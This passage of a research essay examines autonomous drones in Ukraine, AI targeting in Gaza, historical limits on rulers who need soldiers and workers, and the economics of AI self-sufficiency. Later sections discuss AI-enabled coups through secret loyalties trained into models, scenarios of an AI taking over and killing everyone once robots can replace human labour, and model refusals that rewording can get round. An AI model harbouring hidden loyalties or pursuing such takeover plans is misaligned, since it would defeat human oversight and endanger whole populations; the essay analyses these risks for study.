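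The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. CSIS uses "autonomy" for a system that can work out how to achieve a goal in a complex and unpredictable environment. This is much harder than selecting and attacking a target, which is the ordinary test. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande still maintain that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone whose onboard systems plan its route, find its target and decide how to strike it. Yet they also call the V2U fully autonomous and say that Russia is learning from every engagement. A drone that flies to a programmed place and picks a propane tank as its target meets the ordinary definition of autonomy but not CSIS's stricter one.

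If Choussat is right that indiscriminate attacks require less capability from a machine than battle does, the ordinary test matters more for the risk of mass killing. But the Zaporizhzhia drone shows that a weapon that meets the definition can still fail when it has to move around buildings, as it would in any attack on a city.

### Production, prices and casualties

Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million small first-person-view drones. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, it was fielding around 400 types and using hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Even 250,000 a month would be three million a year. Russia also relies on large numbers of drones. In October 2025 it attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 long-range, Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles.

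Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Their share of casualties is harder to establish, because neither army publishes reliable figures. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the defence committee in Ukraine's parliament, told the New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. His estimate includes the wounded and was made before drones became even more common. Drones with human pilots caused nearly all of those casualties.

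Drones with AI guidance are a minority, but their share is growing. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 of them, about 0.5 percent of that year's drone output. Bondar estimated that Ukraine's armed forces wanted half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). They probably did not reach that target. According to EA WorldView, the US-German software company Auterion had promised to send 33,000 AI "strike kits" by the end of that year, which it described as a tenfold increase on its earlier deliveries. McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that no reliable totals exist, but that drones with AI functions seemed to be only a small percentage of the millions in use. Fully autonomous drones must be a much smaller fraction.

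Price is unlikely to keep that fraction small. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, a Russian design made of foam and plywood that began in volunteers' garages. The first model reportedly cost about $300, and the computers found in the autonomous version cost a few hundred dollars, which suggests a total below $1,000. Choussat expected a complete autonomous system to cost thousands, and that may prove right for a weapon that works well. The cheap drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall. Later Molniyas have a second engine, and versions with better cameras and satellite links cost about $5,000.

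Russia uses the cheaper design most. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone that costs around $50,000. The state began financing the Molniya only after it had proved effective at the front. A government that wanted large numbers of autonomous drones could take the same approach, starting with a cheap airframe already in production and changing what is inside it.

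### The people behind the machines

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers surrendered, and Ukraine suffered no casualties. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or about 240 a day.

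Machines that attack without soldiers alongside them are not necessarily autonomous. In Ukraine's first fully uncrewed assault, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people remotely steered dozens of ground vehicles and drones. Zelensky did not claim in his announcement that the robots in the later operation chose their own targets.

A strike by one small drone requires three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If 10,000 drones attacked at once with a separate team for each, they would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. Stuart Russell had this limit in mind when he argued that attacks with tens of thousands of drones require autonomy.

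Long-range attacks need even more preparation. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that hits oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that for each mission he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by analysts and intelligence officers he has never met. A route may contain more than a thousand waypoints. At the time of the interview, the final approach was still mostly manual.

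Software is reducing some of this work. Soldiers can learn to use a self-guiding drone in half an hour to a day, whereas learning to pilot one by hand takes many hours of practice. Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian calls, cuts the labour by 99 percent, according to its founder, who has a financial interest in the product. But software also creates work. Volunteers and company staff had to label huge amounts of drone footage before software could recognize Russian vehicles, and developers have to retrain it whenever Russian forces change their camouflage. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including civilian ones.

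Ukraine has turned to machines largely because it is short of people. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that many front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold five to ten kilometres of front. About 200,000 troops are absent without leave. Drones have allowed the army to keep fighting, but it still depends on the crews who operate them, and those crews have become prime targets. Their vulnerability is a reason to automate their work, apart from any wish to kill more people.

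### Gaza and the speed of approval

Israel used AI differently in its war in Gaza, where software proposed targets and people approved the attacks. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. A program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

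At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, so formal human approval put almost no limit on the number of targets. The armed forces still had to find each person and send an aircraft or other weapon, which took far more labour.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target individually. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account. No one knows how many of the more than 70,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry has recorded followed from the program's suggestions.

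Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people made the final decision, however quickly. Bondar and Mande want the US definition to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons by itself, as well as the drones that carry out the attack. Lavender would meet their definition only if people no longer made that final decision. It matters here because killing on a very large scale has already happened with people approving the strikes. Full human control also requires the person approving a strike to understand what they are approving.

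### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested roughly $54 billion for it, 240 times as much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare.

The budget request is a poor measure of how much autonomy the United States will field. American policy still calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and many of the drones may have human pilots. CSIS thinks buying drones is the easy part and that the armed forces lack software that can coordinate thousands of drones from different makers.

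In January 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported a military trial in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If the report is accurate, the drones outnumbered the people controlling them, which is the reverse of the situation in Ukraine. But supervising a formation in a trial is much easier than fighting with one, and Chinese forces have not used such a swarm in combat.

### From battlefields to whole populations

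The two cases with a specific death count, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, total five deaths, and the only source for two of those is one developer's claim. Piloted and preprogrammed weapons often kill more people in a single night. PBS News' *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026) reports nine deaths from Ukrainian drones in Russia and occupied Crimea in one day's news.

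Autonomous weapons could have killed more people than has been confirmed. A drone with no link to an operator leaves no operator's log and no video, as Small Wars Journal points out, and its explosion may destroy its computer. Investigators learned how the Russian drones worked partly because some failed to explode. A successful attack might look like any other drone strike, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

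The war does provide good evidence about supply. Two countries under heavy pressure can make millions of attack drones a year, and the parts for a crude form of autonomy are cheap and easy to obtain despite sanctions. The war also shows that cutting the radio link no longer stops every drone. It is harder to doubt that a government could build a large autonomous arsenal than it was in 2018, when Turchin had to rely on toy prices.

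Evidence about deaths per drone is much poorer. The largest group in any of these accounts had ten drones, whereas killing a million people might take five million. Hit rates from the front can't reliably show how many people each drone would kill in a city. Soldiers use nets, jammers and dugouts that civilians lack, which would make the rates too low. But the rates mostly describe missions in which a person had already found the target, often a vehicle in the open. Drones attacking a city would have to find people behind walls without help, so the rates could also be too high.

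The closest precedent is the drone attacks around Kherson, a Ukrainian city that small drones can reach from the Russian side of the Dnipro river. In May 2025 the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians there since July 2024. It said the attacks had killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds more, and that many residents had fled. The commission classed the killings as crimes against humanity.

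Russian drone operators in Kherson saw their victims on a screen before they struck, and enough of them were willing to attack civilians that the strikes went on for ten months. Having a person decide on each strike did not protect those civilians, but each attack did take up a pilot's time. Nobody can tell from Kherson how many more would have died if Russia had been able to send thousands of drones at once without pilots.

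## Historical evidence on rulers who need fewer soldiers and workers

Russia found enough drone pilots willing to hunt civilians in Kherson, but rulers who order violence against their own people have had less reliable help, because soldiers sometimes refuse. Rulers have also needed workers to run the economy and pay taxes. Several writers argue that the need for soldiers and workers has restrained rulers more than laws have, and that machines that fight and work would remove that need. No ruler has ever been free of both needs, so the evidence comes from partial cases: armies that would not shoot, states that live on oil, countries that gave conscripts the vote, and genocides.

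### The argument that rulers need people

The economist Noah Smith made the military version of the argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014). He argued that lifelong warriors dominated the battlefield until guns let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot them off their horses. In his view, power then depended on motivating large numbers of armed people, so even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support, and their regimes softened once people lost faith in them. Smith expected autonomous drones to become cheaper than infantry, after which "the few will be able to do whatever they want to the many". He feared rich owners more than rogue AI, and imagined their robots guarding the farms and mines while everyone else went hungry outside.

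The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on property and work. In their theory, elites accepted democracy when they stood to lose less from it and more from repression. A factory is harder to divide among the poor than a landed estate, so its owner has less to fear from voters. Factory owners also gain from schools that train their workers, and workers crowded into cities can strike or riot. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of this research, quotes a remark attributed to the British prime minister Earl Grey, that he widened the vote "to prevent the necessity of revolution". If machines did the work and also put down the riots, most of these reasons to accept democracy would disappear. People living on welfare payments might also demand more redistribution, from which the owners would gain nothing.

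In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that governments need officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion, as well as taxpayers and soldiers. They add that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or let someone else do so. They expect competition between states to push governments into automating all these roles, whether or not anyone wants to be a tyrant. Politicians might keep their titles while following advice from AI systems they no longer understand.

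These accounts describe different outcomes. Smith describes starvation under greedy owners. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests a return to dictatorship, the usual form of government for most of the past five thousand years, though a dictatorship might still feed its people. Kulveit and colleagues allow for anything from a comfortable life without political influence to human extinction. None of these accounts includes a reason for a ruler to want people dead. They describe the loss of a restraint on rulers, and how much that matters depends on how well the restraint has worked.

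### Armies that refused to shoot

The most direct evidence comes from dictators who ordered their armies to put down protests. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) lists 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded the ruler's removal, the police failed to contain it, and the ruler turned to the army. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases, stayed in its barracks or backed the protesters in 15, and staged a coup in six. The table shows these outcomes, counted from the paper's list of cases.

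| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused or changed sides | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 with data |

Dictators therefore lost the army's obedience in just over half of the crises. They often fell even when it obeyed, usually because their own colleagues turned against them. With so few cases, the difference between 13 in 15 rulers falling and 12 in 19 could easily be due to chance. The outcomes five years later differed much more. Four in five countries whose armies refused or changed sides were democracies by then, compared with about one in four of those whose armies attacked.

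Refusal may not have caused the better outcomes. Officers may abandon rulers who are about to lose anyway, and the same popular support that makes an army hesitate may help a new democracy survive. The sample also leaves out rulers who didn't need the army because their police were enough. In the eight crises from 2011 onwards, only Tunisia's army sided with the protesters without taking power.

Peaceful protest is also a fairly small danger to dictators. According to data that Croissant and colleagues cite, it removed 7 percent of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third. So a dictator who wanted to stay in power would have a stronger motive to automate the palace guard than the riot police.

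Autonomous weapons would affect some forms of disloyalty more than others. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that peaceful campaigns tend to make security forces shirk, criticize the government or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns more often lead to desertion and side-switching. A soldier can shirk without openly disobeying, by aiming high or arriving late. Autonomous weapons would not do this unless someone had designed them to, so protesters would lose a kind of help that historical records rarely show.

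Rulers already have ways of making human forces more obedient. One old method, according to the forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, is to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, argues that autocrats also buy loyalty with money and privileges, and recruit volunteers in ways that keep the army distant from society.

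How a ruler's forces are organized seems to strongly affect whether they defect. Dworschak argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that splitting forces into rival units can cause grievances and defection, while splitting them by specialized task makes defection less likely. Peace Science Digest reports his estimate that moving from minimal to moderate specialization cuts an average country's chance of defection during an opposition campaign from 76 percent to 14 percent in a given year. If that is right, an ordinary reorganization can remove most of the risk, and machines would remove some of the rest.

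Scattered refusals also achieve less than whole units changing sides. Myanmar's opposition government estimated that 3,236 soldiers and 9,091 police officers had defected by February 2023, two years after the army seized power. *Dismantling the Junta from Within*, published by IRI, an American organization that supports democracy movements abroad, reports that the monthly rate of defections had fallen by about 90% since 2021, and that there had been none of the mass or senior defections that usually decide such conflicts. Would-be defectors feared having nothing to live on. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people.

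### States that live on oil

Oil wealth lets a government pay its bills without taxing its people much. Both Smith and Kulveit et al. treat oil states as a preview of an automated economy. Smith asks why a country whose rich get everything from robots would avoid Saudi Arabia's "resource curse".

The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. They can also pay for stronger security forces. Finally, oil brings in money without moving many people into the industrial and service jobs that help them organize.

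Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in 2011. They thought comparisons between countries could mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They generally found no such effect, and some of their results pointed towards a benefit for democracy.

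In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the long time span hid a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments nationalized the industry in that decade. Ross and Andersen found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after nationalization. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the results, although it rests on a single period when much else was changing too.

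If they are right, the political effect of machine labour would depend on who receives the income from it. A government that owned the machines, or taxed them heavily, would resemble an oil state after nationalization. If a few companies kept the profits, the government might come to depend on those companies instead of on its citizens. Von Knebel offers another explanation for autocratic oil states, which is that owners fear democracy more when they cannot move their wealth abroad to escape taxes. That would apply more to data centres and robot factories, which are hard to move, than to software, which is easy to move.

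Oil states are poor evidence about whether rulers would kill people they no longer need, because oil income removes only one of a ruler's reasons to please the public. The Gulf monarchies depend less on taxes, but they still rely on human soldiers, police and often foreign workers. Several have used their oil income to give citizens free health care and public jobs, and they have not tried to get rid of the people whose taxes they don't need. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the government's source of income.

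### Mass armies and the vote

If rulers once shared power in return for military service, replacing soldiers with machines would remove that reason to share it. Von Knebel finds support for this in research on conscription. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they also extended political rights, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. The vote was also a more believable reward than a promise of money, which a government could break once the fighting stopped.

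Mass armies may help people who are already demanding the vote, but they don't guarantee it. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war, and the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without allowing its soldiers a free election.

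The link between private weapons and democracy is weaker still. Von Knebel reports little correlation between the two across countries. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the 2011 rebels needed NATO's aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. The timeline in Smith's *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* has a similar problem. One reader points out that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted warriors by about 1500, and asks, "so then where was the democracy?" Another argues that democracy depends on a skilled and fairly prosperous class of fighters, such as the citizen infantry of Athens, rather than on large numbers of easily replaced ones.

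Britain stopped conscripting in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France around the end of the twentieth century. All three now fight with much smaller forces, yet none of them took the vote away. This counts against the claim that military leverage alone keeps democracy going. It does not refute the broader argument that democracy depends on rulers needing their people, because these governments still needed taxpayers, workers and human soldiers, all of whom an AI-dominated world could do without.

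### Genocide without machines

Genocides are stronger evidence against the idea that human soldiers protect people. In Rwanda in 1994, the government and its supporters killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days. They used soldiers, militias and huge numbers of ordinary men, many armed with machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing. With 500,000 to 800,000 deaths, that is between two and five victims per perpetrator.

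The killers did not have to be fanatics. Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and many of them described pressure from other men and fear of the rebel army more than long-standing hatred. The historian Christopher Browning found something similar in a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, most of them middle-aged, who shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland. Before their first massacre, in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. Others dropped out later. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent avoided killing, which was too few to stop the massacres.

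Mass killing could also require very few people at the site, even without the kind of automation discussed here. At the Bełżec death camp, around 30 Germans and about 100 guards murdered more than 430,000 people in under ten months. The whole operation was still labour-intensive, because many thousands of police, railway workers and officials had to find the victims and bring them there.

Genocides fit the argument better than they first seem to, because the restraint Kulveit and colleagues describe protects the groups that supply the army and police, and the victims of genocide have usually been outside those groups. Rwanda's army was almost entirely Hutu. German Jews had lost the right to serve in the army years before the mass killings began. Soldiers have refused orders more often in the cases Croissant and colleagues studied, where the crowds they faced could include their own neighbours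 and relatives.

Machines might therefore make the greatest difference to people who have so far been relatively safe. A ruler can already find people willing to destroy a hated minority, but would find it much harder to get them to kill a large part of the majority, or the families of the soldiers. The Khmer Rouge, however, killed well over a million Cambodians, most of them from the country's ethnic majority. A machine army would leave every group as vulnerable as one with no members in the armed forces.

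### What machines would change

The number of killers would fall most. If one person could direct a thousand autonomous weapons, a genocide like Rwanda's, which had 200,000 participants, might need only a few hundred, plus the people or machines that kept the weapons supplied. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that autonomous forces will still need supply chains, maintenance and organization. Any people doing this work could refuse, but they might be far from the attack and not know what they were helping with.

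Fewer participants would make preparations easier to hide. Three months before the Rwandan genocide, an informant who had trained militiamen warned United Nations peacekeepers about lists of Tutsi and hidden weapons. The United Nations did not act in time, but without him it might not have had such a specific warning. The killing would be much harder to keep secret, since satellites can photograph empty towns and survivors have phones. Secrecy would help a ruler most in the days before an attack, when outsiders or the intended victims could still act.

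Machines could also kill faster than people. In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, killers who tired and had to search for victims murdered 5,000 or more people a day. A drone swarm could in principle kill that many in an hour, although people hiding indoors would slow it down. For a ruler, speed mainly reduces the time in which foreign governments could intervene or officers could change their minds. The killing in Rwanda largely ended when a rebel army defeated the government that July, but a government with a strong machine army might not be defeated.

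Mass killing also requires finding the victims. Rwandan identity cards stated each person's ethnic group, and neighbours could point out those who had hidden their cards. Surveillance could replace some of this local knowledge and reduce the need for informants, though errors in its data could help some people escape. By 2019 at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance, according to a Carnegie index that the same essay cites.

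A ruler with machines in place of soldiers and workers would still need a motive for mass killing, and might still find the survivors hard to govern. Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether such rulers would need popular support. One argued that they would need it less, because raw materials and robots will come to matter more than people. Another answered that rulers will still need people to accept their authority, because no number of robots can secure mines against a hostile population unless the ruler is "willing to kill them all". Both may be right. A ruler who doesn't need the population could buy its consent, which would cost little in a rich automated economy, or could drive people out or kill them. Most rulers would probably choose to pay, but automation would weaken one reason not to expel or kill people, which is that doing so has until now also destroyed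 the workforce.

### How a small group could seize power

Automated forces could also put a more dangerous person in charge. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist, and each of them can refuse or warn others. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists would reduce the number of people needed, perhaps to a handful.

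The most open route would be for a head of state to insist that military systems obey him personally and then replace the officials who objected. A company executive, or anyone else able to tamper with training, could instead give a system a secret loyalty before the armed forces adopted it. Because AI systems now help build their successors, an undetected loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Even without control of an army, a small group with exclusive access to much better AI might use it to plan, win political influence and break into other people's military systems.

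Davidson and his co-authors think a coup could succeed with only part of the army automated. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the armed forces waited to see who would win. A small autonomous force that took the capital might succeed in the same way, since human commanders would then have to decide whether to start a civil war. This is the strongest part of their case because it draws on how coups have worked. The idea that AI systems could have secret loyalties has no comparable historical test, and its plausibility depends on how well inspectors can examine those systems.

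Such a coup matters for mass-casualty risk even if it kills few people, because the winner would owe little to generals, party colleagues or voters. In 12 of the 19 crackdowns that Croissant and colleagues studied, the ruler fell anyway, and most of those rulers fell because insiders turned against them. An autocrat whose machines took orders from nobody else would have fewer insiders to worry about.

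The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A commenter on the essay argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, since the plotters could not easily use other people to check what the systems were doing. This might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a considerable risk of death. It is an economic question how long an AI system would need human workers after such a takeover.

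### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

One proposed safeguard is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. A soldier may obey such an order because he fears punishment, whereas an AI system has no family for a ruler to threaten. Soldiers also protect one another. *Warfare* (2026) cites research in which up to 45 percent of American soldiers and 60 percent of Marines said they would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine could record every order and attack, but the record would help only if someone independent could read it.

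Current AI models refuse many such requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight language models 322 prompts asking for help in breaking the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 percent. Even at 98 percent, about six prompts would succeed, and a determined user could reword the others and try again. The framework paper calls the refusals "fragile" and states that they are not guaranteed to last through long exchanges or when the models act more independently.

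The experiment also tested chatbots giving advice, whereas the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had a list of objects to recognize and could not judge whether attacking a petrol station was lawful. Refusal would have to come from a more capable system that assigned the targets, and a ruler could bypass it by loading a simpler program onto the weapons.

Replacing officers with copies of one AI model could also make it less likely that an unlawful order meets any refusal. Suppose the order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Ten copies of one model with the same 10 percent chance would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal would stay close to 10 percent. Real officers influence each other, so 65 percent is too high, but they are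 unlikely to be as similar as copies. The same uniformity would help if the model refused reliably, because the ruler could not find a more obedient copy.

Training autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders is more useful against a rogue officer or a thief than against a government that controls the developer, because whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, and a ruler can also change the law. This safeguard also conflicts with human control, and the conflict is unresolved. A weapon that can reject its commander's order on legal grounds has to interpret the situation itself, and if it is misaligned or mistaken, it may reject an order to stop.

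### Dividing command among several people

Automation removes people who might refuse an order, and dividing command among several people restores some of that check. U.S. nuclear forces are a partial model. More than one person must act to launch a missile, which protects against one officer who goes mad or changes sides, but the president has sole authority to order a launch. A government could copy this arrangement for drone swarms and still leave one person with the power to start a massacre.

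The American requirement of appropriate human judgement over the use of force calls for some human involvement, but not for the agreement of several people who answer to different institutions. Three generals whom the same ruler appointed and can dismiss are a much weaker check on that ruler than a general, a judge and a member of the opposition.

Dworschak's results suggest that how command is divided matters as much as the number of people. Specialized services, each with its own task, defected less often than rival ones. Putting one officer in charge of the drones' navigation and another in charge of their weapons might therefore leave the ruler as secure as before. To check the ruler, each body would need the power to stop the whole operation, and rulers have reason to resist that.

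Spreading control of AI would help against plotters who have exclusive access to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Opponents of a coup would then have comparable systems. But each additional holder of a dangerous capability could misuse it or have it stolen.

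A government could require several independent bodies to approve any use of autonomous weapons inside its own borders and still let its armed forces react quickly to a foreign attack. The most common objection to divided command is that it is too slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act faster than a commander can intervene, and an army that needed three signatures for each shot would lose to one that needed none. The objection is much weaker for domestic use, because unarmed civilians don't attack at machine speed. The government would have to introduce the approval rule while it still needed human soldiers, since later it would have less reason to agree.

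## Economic evidence on whether AI and people could do without each other's labour

An AI system that took power, alone or on behalf of a few plotters, would at first have the same reason as a human ruler to keep its workers alive, which is that it needs their labour. People also have a reason not to switch off the machines that feed them. As robots take over more work, the AI loses less by killing people, while people lose more by switching it off.

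### Why killing everyone might be suicide for an AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, made this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to the whole human race dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answered that the AI would then lose too, because power stations need human crews and spare parts that other people make. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years, and only a few organizations in the world can carry out each step in making new ones. Engineers keep much of the skill in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, so outsiders have found it hard to copy.

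An AI might work out how to do all this alone, but it would have to practise first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. That is reassuring only while such practice looks unusual, and a company that automated its chip factory to save money would give an AI the same practice openly.

AI Impacts also assumes that the AI wants to survive so that it can pursue its long-term goals. A system without such goals might not mind dooming itself, though it would have less reason to kill people. One reader objected that the argument overlooks partial remedies an AI might find. For example, stockpiled chips and spare parts could keep it running for some years.

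Turchin reached a similar conclusion in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Scenarios in which AI kills everyone often rely on nanomachines because these would be quick to build, easy to hide and independent of human workers. Turchin argued that only the independence is essential, and that ordinary robots could provide it. An AI without robots could still kill everyone, but it would not survive either. In his scenario, an AI of limited intelligence takes control of one country, probably behind a human figurehead, and has robots there build more robots before it attacks anyone else.

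He thought building the robots might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He also thought the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and other countries could see it and bomb it in the meantime. These two estimates can both be right only if robots can multiply very fast.

### How many people AI still needs

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still did the repairs and there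 were too few robots to replace them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differed by decades on when AI would become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

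Much of their disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands, and that a robot that needs repair every week will never pay for itself. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't, even though the company has grown a great deal.

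Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten skill. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on these skills, because chip production limits their growth. She also argues that future systems may learn as a capable newcomer would, by reading the manuals and improving through trial and error. This second answer is harder to test in advance, and her ten-year forecast depends on it for all the minor jobs that nobody would bother to automate separately.

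Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain from mines to data centres, and she would like somebody to do so and track how the number of people needed falls.

### How fast robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, divided the growth of an automated economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones while it advises them and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that better individual work would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a twelvefold increase that they rounded down to about tenfold. Multiplying the first two figures may count part of the gain twice, because the best companies probably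 owe some of their lead to having the best workers.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that build more factories, so the whole system could replicate without people, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, on the reasoning that smaller machines can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do. Laboratory results so far give little reason to expect the third stage soon, but the second would be enough for Turchin's scenario.

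The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that with today's physical technology, and plenty of AI to run it, the first doubling of a fully automated system would take about a year, though in one place they write "a few years". They used two methods:

- American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce its own value. Factories that ran day and night under better management might need a year or less.
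- A humanoid robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly, and for savings on human labour, brings the estimate back to about a year.

The manufacturing estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. These need a lot of capital per dollar of output, and a self-replicating economy would have to double them too, so two years may be too short as a starting estimate.

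Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. From the history of other industries, they think the number of robots will double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. If the first doubling takes T years and the doubling time halves after every k doublings, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

kT(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2kT

If the first doubling takes one year, the limit is six years for k = 3, with a range from two years (k = 1) to ten (k = 5). If the first doubling takes three years, the limit for k = 3 is 18 years. Shortages of energy or materials would slow growth before it reached the limit. Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to the fastest possible pace, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. On their figures, Turchin's year would allow roughly one doubling,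 which is enough only if the AI starts with a country that already has a large share of world industry.

### Robot numbers in 2026

Actual growth is much slower. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 factory employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, about one for every nine.

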